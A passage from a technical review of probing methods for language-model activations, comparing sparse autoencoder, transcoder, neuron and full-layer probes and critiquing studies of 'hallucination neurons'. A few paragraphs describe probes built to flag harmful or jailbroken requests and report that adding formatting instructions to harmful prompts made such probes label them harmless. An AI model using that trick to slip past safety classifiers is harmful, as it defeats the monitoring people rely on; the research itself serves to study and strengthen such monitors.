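In another experiment, they gave a logistic regression the top 20 principal components of every token in the text. This probe's AUC averaged 0.874 over the 46 tasks with individual scores, compared with 0.934 for logistic regression on the whole layer at the last token. It did better on only one task.

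| Task | Whole layer, last token | 20 components of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spam messages | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Question and answer match | 0.926 | 0.729 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.541 |
| Neither implied nor contradicted | 0.856 | 0.551 |

The losses are small for topic and style and very large for tasks that depend on how two statements relate. This would be expected if the first 20 components mostly contain information about topic and style. But the probe has 20,480 inputs for a text of 1,024 tokens, so some of the losses may come from overfitting instead of from the discarded components.

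### Scarce, imbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better when training data were poor, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful units is less able to fit noise. The same argument applies to a probe on a few neurons.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples, and separately 19 class ratios between 5% and 95% positive. Adding SAE probes to the baselines did not meaningfully improve average performance at any size or ratio. The result is least informative for the smallest training sets, where most methods had perfect validation scores. They broke these ties in favour of the SAE probes, so the choice of method there didn't depend on which was better.

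To study the effect of mislabelled data, they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on correct ones. They also flipped validation labels, which made those labels unreliable for choosing a method, so they compared one SAE probe with k = 128 directly with logistic regression on the whole layer. The SAE probe again did no better on average.

Very small probes seem to have an advantage on one dataset with natural labelling errors, a set of sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the 1,000 labels checked. Measured against the vote, a single SAE unit, a probe on 128 units and logistic regression on the whole layer were about equally accurate. On the disputed sentences, the single unit did best, the 128-unit probe came second and logistic regression was well behind.

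However, this comparison favors classifiers that fit the original labels poorly. With only two classes, a classifier that agrees with the vote on a disputed sentence contradicts its original label, so random guessing would score 50%. Because the three classifiers were about equally accurate overall, the one that did best on the disputed quarter of the sentences must have done worse on the rest. For example, a 12-point lead on the disputed sentences implies a 4-point deficit on the other three-quarters.

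In the last setting, the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts for three tasks, changed the names or used cartoon characters in three others, and used existing harder versions of two more. Logistic regression on the whole layer generally held up better than an SAE probe. A probe that depends on a few units can fail when those units don't respond to the new examples. For instance, one SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French because it did not respond to the French phrase.

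They also tested whether irrelevant units caused the drop in AUC on the shifted data. They had a language model rank the eight selected units by how relevant each unit's description was to the task, then dropped the least relevant units. Keeping only the top-ranked unit raised AUC on the shifted data in two of three tasks, but only by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

### The case for learned features

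Preliminary work at Anthropic in 2024 contributed much to the expectation that learned features would make better probe inputs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biology. They used the hidden state in the middle of two models, a small 18-layer model and the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text. The feature probes could use all the SAE's units, with an L1 penalty to keep most weights at zero.

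With max pooling, the feature probes matched or slightly beat probes on the raw activations on synthetic test prompts. On prompts written by people, probes on Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better. The feature probes did best on prompts that Bricken and colleagues had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, which writes data as strings of letters and digits, reaching an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

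The features also exposed a flaw in the training data. One feature that responded to instructions about academic formatting had a large weight towards "harmless", because such instructions happened to be more common in the harmless prompts. When Bricken and colleagues added formatting instructions to harmful prompts, both kinds of probe labelled almost all of them harmless. Suffixes they derived from the raw activations with the largest weights were far less effective. They expected MLP neurons to be the next best way of finding such flaws, but did not test them.

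Another of their results makes it harder to credit the features for the good scores. They subtracted the SAE's approximation x̂ from the activations x and trained a probe on the remainder, x − x̂, which is the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. This probe did about as well as probes trained on the features or the raw activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate each feature, which leaves a small copy of it in the remainder.

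Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline, and a better way of pooling makes them stronger still. To pool the raw activations, they had taken the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate separately, which Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly. This makes sense if the coordinates mean little individually. Kantamneni and colleagues instead fitted a probe that learns which tokens to use:

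score = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ), with αₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v reads the label from it.

With last-token pooling, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Max pooling over the SAE's units raised this share to 19.6%, which could explain Anthropic's result. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines also included the token-weighting probe. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 tasks with individual scores, although Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 tasks. Most of the apparent advantage of features therefore disappeared, but that advantage came from only a few tasks.

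Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse probes generalise better. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks (text added to a prompt to stop a model from refusing), then tested them on new datasets with different jailbreaks. A linear probe on the whole layer was nearly perfect on both the original and the new data. The best single SAE unit did worse, even after the team had trained the SAE further on chat conversations. Probes on five or more units came close to the full-layer probe on the original data but lost more accuracy on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. As with neurons in earlier work, selecting units by mean difference rather than by L1 weights made little difference.

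Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to treating this as a test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than a full-layer probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A fairer test of interpretability would let people choose the probe's units based on what they understand about them. A DeepMind team member replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs, because it implied that either the SAE had missed the right concept or the model had no such concept.

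Whichever side is right, the full layer was the better choice of inputs for the probe. But if Marks is right, the result also weakens the case for expecting a few neurons to generalise better than a whole layer, since that case rests on the same idea about depending on few inputs.

### Neurons against transcoder units

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same 113 tasks to compare MLP hidden units with transcoder units in eight language models. They ranked both kinds of unit by mean difference and fitted logistic regressions with an L1 penalty.

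Average AUC for one unit appears in two tables, with different values. Each cell below gives the neurons' score first and the transcoder's second. The scores for 4 and 16 units come from the second table.

| Model | 1 unit, first table | 1 unit, second table | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 / 0.845 | 0.883 / 0.843 | 0.908 / 0.888 | 0.925 / 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 / 0.832 | 0.877 / 0.849 | 0.899 / 0.888 | 0.919 / 0.907 |
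| Qwen 3 8B | 0.851 / 0.806 | 0.876 / 0.829 | 0.902 / 0.877 | 0.921 / 0.900 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.833 / 0.794 | 0.864 / 0.819 | 0.891 / 0.866 | 0.909 / 0.890 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.811 / 0.762 | 0.837 / 0.785 | 0.866 / 0.837 | 0.886 / 0.859 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.834 / 0.792 | 0.855 / 0.811 | 0.881 / 0.858 | 0.902 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.851 / 0.780 | 0.872 / 0.802 | 0.897 / 0.854 | 0.913 / 0.882 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 / 0.802 | 0.861 / 0.817 | 0.888 / 0.863 | 0.906 / 0.887 |

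Neurons did better in every cell. In the second table, one neuron beat one transcoder unit by more than 0.005 on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks, depending on the model. It lost by more than 0.005 on 6 to 18 tasks, mostly ones involving two-word phrases. The neurons' average lead shrank from about 0.05 with one unit to 0.02 with 16, mostly between one unit and four. For the two Gemma 3 models, the lead was no smaller with 16 units than with four.

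The differences between the two tables are often as large as half the lead. The neuron inputs may explain part of this, since Shabalin and Piotrowski describe them as "dense" in one table and as split by sign in the other. But most of the transcoder scores changed too, so the inputs can't be the only difference. The result has the same direction in both tables, though its size sometimes depends on which table is right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lead is 0.011 in one table and 0.040 in the other.

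Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose the best layer for each task by its test AUC, which makes all the scores too high. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers. If they were all equally good for some task and each measured AUC had an independent random error of 0.02, the best would look about 0.04 better than it is. The layers are tested on the same examples, so their errors are correlated and the effect is probably smaller. Choosing layers this way raises the scores of both neurons and transcoders, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

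Units trained to be specific predict labels less well than neurons do, probably partly because the predictions are measured by AUC. Suppose a transcoder unit is active on 60% of positive examples and never on a negative one. It can't rank the other 40% of positives above the negatives, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A neuron that is active to some degree on everything reaches the same AUC if its average is only 1.2 standard deviations higher on positives. A second such transcoder unit that covers another 20% of the positives would raise the transcoder's AUC to 0.90, which would explain why the gap narrows as k grows. This also fits Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes.

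Other measurements by Shabalin and Piotrowski support this explanation. Many transcoder units are close copies of single neurons. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such copies make up about 9% of one transcoder's units but 64% of its activations. In a nearby layer, the typical copy is active about a third as often as its neuron. If the copy is inactive when the neuron is weakly active, the copy loses information that a probe could have used.

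### Scores from different papers

The two sets of results come from different models, so the gap between them can't be attributed only to using 16 neurons instead of a whole layer. Sixteen neurons in Gemma 3 4B reach an average AUC of 0.919, and logistic regression on a whole layer of Gemma 2 9B averages 0.934 on the 46 tasks with individual scores, a difference of 0.015.

Subtracting one average from the other isn't a valid way to measure the loss. The averages come from different models, and one covers 113 tasks while the other covers 46. The neurons are MLP hidden units, while the full-layer probe uses the hidden state. The neuron scores also come from whichever layer did best on the test data for each task, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 throughout. The loss on a single model could be several times larger than the difference between the averages, or there could be none.

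None of these studies compares the k best neurons with k principal components and the whole layer in the same model. Kantamneni and colleagues tested PCA and the whole layer but not neurons, while Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons but not PCA or the whole layer. Nanda and colleagues came closer in their image-recognition tests, but they chose neurons at random. This comparison would take little extra work, since anyone who has recorded a layer's activations can fit all three probes to them. Researchers would need to choose the layer on validation data and treat MLP hidden units and the hidden state separately.

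## Whether a probe on few neurons is simpler

Calling a probe on ten neurons "simpler" than one on a whole layer can mean that it has fewer weights to fit, is less able to memorise its training data, takes less information to describe, takes less compute to run, or is easier for a person to inspect. A ten-neuron probe is not simpler in all of these senses, and choosing the neurons adds complexity that a count of weights leaves out.

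### Fewer weights

Suppose an MLP layer has 10,240 hidden units and the label is yes or no.

| | Ten neurons | 20 principal components | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to fit with labels | 10 | 20 | 10,240 |
| Activations needed per prediction | 10 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Multiplications per prediction | 10 | 10,240 | 10,240 |

The figure of 10,240 multiplications for PCA assumes that the experimenter merges the components and the probe into one weight per neuron.

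A probe on few neurons can still have many parameters. A linear probe needs separate weights for each label, so 400 neurons and 45 part-of-speech tags require 18,000 weights. The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fits k averages and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances for each label, where k is the number of neurons. That is 65 numbers per label for ten neurons and 11,475 for 150. A linear probe on all 768 coordinates of a BERT layer fits only 769 per label.

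### Less capacity to memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. No general rule connects the words with their tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its activations and memorise the tag that goes with it. For words missing from the training set, it can only guess. This is a control task, and selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

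selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They used the first layer of ELMo and compared linear probes with probes that were themselves small neural networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
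| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes perform similarly on the real task but differently on the control task. Hewitt and Liang also noticed that the larger network often labeled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspect it was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

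The probe limited to 10 directions is in effect a probe on a reduced layer. One matrix projects the layer's 1,024 coordinates onto 10 directions, and a second assigns each tag its weights on those directions. Both matrices are fitted to the labels. This cuts the number of parameters to fit from about 46,000 to about 10,700. Accuracy barely falls, so lower capacity is not an advantage unique to selected neurons.

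Durrani and colleagues measured selectivity before and after selecting neurons. The results for BERT were:

| Task | Neurons selected | Selectivity, all 9,984 | Selectivity, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 16.3 | 29.2 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 7.3 | 15.1 |

For parts of speech, accuracy on random tags fell from about 82% to 64%, while accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.2 points. Selectivity also rose for every task in the other three models.

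This is good evidence that the smaller probes memorise less, but it doesn't show that the ranking is the reason. A probe on any 400 neurons would have less capacity than one on 9,984, and Durrani and colleagues don't report selectivity for random sets of the same size. They also seem to have used the same neurons for both tasks, although they had chosen them for the real task. It would be fairer to choose a new set of neurons for the random tags.

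Selectivity depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0), although it was slightly less accurate on real tags. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to a word's identity being harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. This method reached 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. If the activations identify each word clearly, even a modest probe can attach random tags to them.

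A probe for French that relied on sentence length could have high selectivity, because the control task tests only for memorised words. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe is merely powerful, and goes too far in taking a high value to mean that the network "genuinely encodes" the property.

A control task has to match the shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of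 position and removes everything else. On average, the real probes' AUC was higher than the shuffled control's by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### A shorter description

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure simplicity in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. How many bits must she send so that Bob can recover every label? If she sends him a probe first, the total is

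L = bits to describe the probe − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | aᵢ)

where p is the probability that the probe gives the correct label. A label costs 1 bit if that probability is 0.5, but only 0.15 bits if it is 0.9. A more complicated probe is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe.

Voita and Titov estimate L in two ways. The variational code treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and she and Bob both train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the next block, then they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The online code is short when the probe can learn the property from few examples.

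They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. The online code gives a similar ratio, 96 to 515. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags, so its selectivity is negative, but the real tags have the shorter code.

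Durrani and colleagues suggested comparing code length with the number of neurons their method selects. They noted that the two measures agree on one point, since layer 1 of ELMo has both the shortest code for parts of speech and the largest number of selected neurons.

### The cost of naming neurons

For a probe on selected neurons, the description has to include which neurons they are. In Gemma 3 4B, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, searched all 34 layers for MLP hidden units that predict whether the model's answer to a question is wrong. Each layer has 10,240 units, which makes 348,160 candidates. Naming one of them takes

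log₂ 348,160 ≈ 18.4 bits

Naming ten takes slightly less than ten times as much, because their order doesn't matter:

log₂ (348,160! / (10! × 348,150!)) ≈ 10 × 18.4 − log₂ 10! ≈ 184.1 − 21.8 ≈ 162 bits

With 100 yes-or-no examples, Alice could send all the labels in 100 bits without any probe. A probe on ten neurons chosen from the whole network can't shorten that message, however well it predicts the labels.

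The bits needed to name neurons matter less as the number of examples grows. Suppose each weight and constant takes 5 bits. A one-neuron probe then takes about 28 bits to describe, and a ten-neuron probe about 217. If the one-neuron probe predicts each label with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, encoding a label takes 0.72 bits on average. If the ten-neuron probe's confidence and accuracy are both 90%, a label takes 0.47 bits. The total for the probe and labels together is then shorter with ten neurons only above about 750 examples.

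Principal components do well on this measure because Bob can compute them from the activations he already has. To identify them, Alice only has to tell him how many to keep. At 5 bits per number, a probe on the first 20 components takes about 105 bits, half as many as the probe on ten neurons. The probe still has to predict the labels well, though, and one on the first 20 components often doesn't. Alice doesn't have to name any neurons for a probe on the whole layer either, but she may have to describe thousands of weights.

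### Neurons that look good by chance

Using the labels to choose the neurons also increases the risk of overfitting, because the search adds capacity beyond that of the probe itself. Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have too little capacity to memorise patterns associated with the property, which is true when the neurons are fixed in advance.

With 16 examples, half of them positive, a neuron unrelated to the label has a 2 in 12,870 chance of ranking all the positives above all the negatives, or all of them below. If 10,000 such neurons are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one separates the examples perfectly.

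With 200 examples, perfect separation by chance is out of the question, but the best neuron can still look useful. For n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, an uninformative neuron has an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)) = √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.041

when n₁ and n₀ are both 100. The AUC is roughly Gaussian, and the highest of 10,000 independent Gaussian draws is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best neuron's AUC on the training data is therefore about

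0.5 + 3.85 × 0.041 ≈ 0.66

Also counting neurons whose values are lower on positives doubles the number of chances but raises the best neuron's AUC by less than 0.01. With 348,160 neurons, the best would reach about 0.69. A probe on the ten best of the 10,000 would reach a training AUC of roughly 0.87, because it can add up their chance differences. On new data, all of these probes would average 0.5.

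Real neurons are correlated, so 10,000 of them offer fewer independent chances and the best score by luck would be somewhat lower. Using more examples also lowers it. With 1,000 balanced examples, the best of 10,000 independent neurons would score only about 0.57 by luck.

Cavus and colleagues report AUC on held-out examples, which greatly affects how to read their weaker results. For Gemma 3 4B, eight neurons reached 0.974 on biomedical questions, but four reached only 0.628 on a set of web questions. If 0.628 were a training score from 200 examples, it would be lower than luck alone should produce. On held-out data, it suggests that the neurons contain a little information about wrong answers.

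The remedy is to treat every choice that uses the labels as part of training:

1. Set aside a test set before looking at any scores.
2. Split the remaining data into several parts. For each combination of layer, k and penalty, rank the neurons and fit the probe on all parts but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has had its turn.
3. Pick the combination with the best average score, then rank and fit again on all the training data.
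4. Score the resulting probe once on the test set.

A common mistake is to rank the neurons on all the data and cross-validate only the final fit. In the case with 200 examples and 10,000 neurons, a probe on the ten best would still score above 0.8, because the examples in each left-out part had already been used to choose the neurons.

Shuffling the training labels is a further check, provided the experimenter repeats the whole neuron search with the shuffled labels. Refitting only the final probe on the original neurons would not measure the advantage gained from searching.

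### Swapping rankings and classifiers

Even with clean test data, a probe's accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on the neurons. Researchers had usually judged a ranking by giving its top neurons to the same kind of probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two effects by giving the top neurons from one kind of probe's ranking to another kind of probe.

They used seven rankings: those from linear-probe weights, the greedy Gaussian search and mean differences, the reverse of each, and a random one. For each ranking, they trained both a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top k neurons, for k up to 150. The neurons were hidden-state coordinates from three layers of M-BERT, and the labels were grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

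In almost half of the 156 cases, all the rankings in their original order did better than the random ranking, which did better than all the reversed ones, as one would hope. The remaining cases fell into two groups.

In one group, which included most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons, once the number of neurons, k, passed a certain point. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation, since many parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, consist of a small set of words. The linear classifier was more selective with every ranking once k was large enough. This is consistent with the number of parameters in a Gaussian probe growing with the square of k.

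In the other group, the Gaussian classifier failed, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common label. The linear classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian classifier did with its own ranking. Few of the informative neurons in these cases had Gaussian activations, so the Gaussian classifier modelled them badly.

Someone who compared each ranking only through its own probe would have judged the Gaussian ranking good in the first group and bad in the second, but the difference came mostly from the classifier. Rankings can still be compared by accuracy if the classifier stays the same. Each classifier did significantly better with a ranking in its original order than with a random one, and better with a random one than with a reversed one, so all three rankings put informative neurons nearer the top.

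Somewhat unexpectedly, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when the sets of neurons were small. Its own ranking gave better results only with larger sets. A claim that one ranking is better therefore needs to specify the number of neurons, k, and the classifier, and is more convincing if it holds for two different classifiers.

Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as an answer to this problem. If a solver proves that no other set of k neurons gives a linear probe a lower loss, a poor result can't be due to a poor ranking. But the proof has the gaps described earlier, and even a complete search would find only the neurons that work best for that linear classifier, while another classifier might do better with different ones.

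The proof also concerns only the training loss, so it doesn't protect against choosing neurons that fit the training data by chance, and a more thorough search is more likely to find such neurons. With six or more neurons, ranking by L1 weights did slightly better on held-out data than the method the proof covers. With eight, its average F1 was 0.906, compared with 0.902. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the two methods used different losses and started from different numbers of preselected neurons, but it does show that the guarantee is of little use for predicting performance on new data.

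### Cheaper to run

The probe accounts for very little of the computation. In a model with four billion parameters, replacing a probe on 10,240 hidden units with one on ten neurons reduces the total computation by less than a thousandth of a percent.

The network still has to run up to the highest layer that contains a selected neuron. Durrani and colleagues point out that if the useful neurons are all in lower layers, the rest of the forward pass is unnecessary. This would work for part-of-speech tagging with XLNet or the transformer version of ELMo, whose selected neurons are mostly in the lower layers. BERT's selected neurons come from every layer, so little or none of the pass could be skipped. A full-layer probe on a low layer would allow the same saving, because the saving depends on the choice of layer, not the number of neurons.

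Selecting MLP hidden units saves some computation in the last layer that the probe needs. Each unit depends on one weighted sum of the layer's input, or two in a gated layer, so the experimenter can compute the ten selected units and skip the others. This doesn't work for coordinates of the hidden state after that layer, because each one depends on all the MLP's hidden units. None of these savings matter if the probe only monitors a model that is already running for another purpose, such as answering a user.

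Storage is a better reason to use few inputs. At two bytes per activation, storing 10,240 neurons for a billion tokens takes about 20 terabytes, while storing ten takes 20 gigabytes. Twenty principal components would take 40 gigabytes, so reducing the layer saves almost as much space. Either way, the experimenter has to choose what to keep before discarding the rest, and probing for a new property may require different neurons.

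### Easier to inspect

A person can inspect ten neurons by looking at the text that activates each one and the sign and size of its weight. This is impractical for 10,240 neurons. Twenty components are few enough to inspect, but each one mixes thousands of neurons.

Even a single neuron can be hard to inspect, however. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. When they searched 10 billion tokens for the text that activated it most, 16 of the top 20 examples involved German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would miss everything else the neuron responds to.

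Ranking neurons by probe weight can select one like B in the earlier example, which activates on text unrelated to the property. Ranking by mean difference leaves such neurons out, which makes the probe easier to understand but sometimes less accurate.

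## Whether the selected neurons are unique and what they mean

A probe that predicts a property well from ten neurons shows that those ten are enough. Another ten might do equally well, and the selected ten might respond to many things besides the property. Both possibilities matter for any claim that a network represents a property in particular neurons.

### Why an L1 penalty chooses almost arbitrarily

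A small example shows how an L1 penalty drops one of two correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons, x₁ and x₂, have correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with a label y that is +1 or −1, and a correlation of 0.97 with each other. All three have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The arithmetic is simplest for a probe that predicts y by least squares, minimising

½ × average of (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

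A neuron gets a non-zero weight only if its covariance with the error left by the rest of the probe exceeds λ. With λ = 0.4, x₁ gets a weight of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The covariance of x₂ with the remaining error is then 0.49 − 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.393, just under 0.4, so its weight stays at zero. If x₁ were missing, x₂ would get a weight of 0.09 and the probe would be almost as accurate.

Which neurons the probe keeps can depend on the training sample. With 500 training examples, the difference between the two measured correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.011, slightly more than the true difference of 0.01. The probe would keep only x₁ in about 74% of samples, only x₂ in 12%, and both in 14%.

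A zero weight therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant on the probing dataset. To find them all, they suggest repeatedly removing the selected neurons and searching among the rest, until the remaining neurons no longer predict the label. The second round is enough to show how replaceable the first set was.

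A cheaper check is to repeat the selection on different samples of the data and compare the resulting sets. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Two sets of ten neurons that share six contain 14 distinct neurons, so their overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43. This is below 60% because each unshared neuron adds to the denominator. For comparison, if a layer had ten pairs of interchangeable neurons and the penalty selected one from each pair by a coin flip, two selections would share five neurons on average, for an overlap of about 0.33.

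### Neurons that predict false answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false answer from a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that less than 0.1% of a model's MLP hidden units are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. They had the model answer each question in TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions the model always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly, leaving out refusals.

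The probe's inputs were not the raw activations. For each neuron, Gao and colleagues computed the size of its contribution relative to the output of the whole MLP,

cⱼ = |aⱼ| × ‖dⱼ‖ / ‖MLP output‖

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, dⱼ is the direction it adds to the output, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They averaged this over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over the other tokens. An L1-penalised logistic regression then had to pick out the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, so that it would not select neurons that are active on any answer or on any text from a false response. The absolute value discards the sign of the activation, although Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two signs of a gated unit correspond to nearly unrelated inputs.

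The researchers tested the neurons on one sampled answer per question, with equal numbers of true and false answers. Across six models, the selected neurons were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same number of random neurons on three sets of real questions. Results were more mixed on a fourth set, which asked about things that don't exist. There, the selected neurons reached 95.9% accuracy in Gemma 3 27B but only 43.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons reached 50.6%. The paper's statement that the selected neurons did better in every model and setting is therefore not quite right.

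Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection, with some changes, in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. In Gemma 3 4B, nine neurons reached an AUC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, and eight reached 0.974 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. MedGemma scored lower, but its best and worst datasets were the same. Detection therefore replicates, at least within this model family.

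Cavus and colleagues' suggestion that the finding replicates more strongly than in the original is less clear. They subtract 0.5 from each AUC and compare the result with the original's accuracy advantage over random neurons. These are different measures with different baselines, so their gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA can't be ranked against the original's 0.149. They also attribute the original's figures to a different model family, but the figures match its results for Gemma 3 4B.

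Balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on true answers and its accuracy on false ones, allows a closer comparison. It equals ordinary accuracy on a balanced test set. Every probe in the table was trained only on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Original, random neurons | Original, selected neurons | Re-examination, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 76.9% | 71.2% |
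| BioASQ | 56.0% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 59.7% | 70.7% | 65.3% |

The original did better on two of the three and used more neurons, about 35 compared with nine. So the number of "hallucination neurons" in Gemma 3 4B depends partly on the penalty's strength. Gao and colleagues tuned their penalty for detection accuracy plus the model's performance on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed.

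### What the labels measure

Both studies dropped questions that a model answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. This gives cleaner labels, but it also makes the two classes differ in difficulty as well as truth, because questions that a model gets right ten times out of ten are mostly easy for it and those it gets wrong ten times are mostly hard. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would separate the two classes well without being sensitive to whether the answer is false.

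The dropped cases would have best distinguished these explanations. If a model answers the same question correctly four times and incorrectly six times, difficulty is the same for all ten answers, so a neuron that still separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones must be responding to something other than difficulty.

The original study tested on single sampled answers, which brings questions with both correct and incorrect answers back into the test data and makes the task harder. Cavus and colleagues labeled only questions with ten correct or ten incorrect answers, so their held-out scores seem to apply only to clear-cut cases. They also counted refusals as incorrect. A question with ten refusals would therefore be labeled hallucinated even though the model had made nothing up, and refusals are probably easy to detect.

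The original study also tested the probes on each model's base version, before the training that turns it into an assistant, and they still worked, with AUCs well above 0.5. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neural signature of hallucination arises during pretraining. A signature of difficult questions would presumably arise then too, so we can't tell from this result which of the two the probes detect.

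### How stable the selection is

Cavus and colleagues ran three checks on the neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B. They looked for unselected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 in either direction, repeated the selection on five bootstrap resamples, and compared the selected set with the neurons that have the largest weights under an L2 penalty. A bootstrap resample is the same size as the original data but is drawn from it with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the original examples.

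| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close correlate | Average Jaccard overlap | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine and reached an AUC of 0.820. In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated closely with at least one neuron outside the set.

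That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Searching nearly 350,000 neurons for the best partner will turn up some correlation by chance, although only about 0.2 with 500 examples. More importantly, there is no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, and if most neurons in these layers have such a partner, having one does little to distinguish the selected neurons. Some of the correlation may also come from how the inputs are computed, because the contributions of all the neurons in a layer are divided by the same number, so they tend to rise and fall together.

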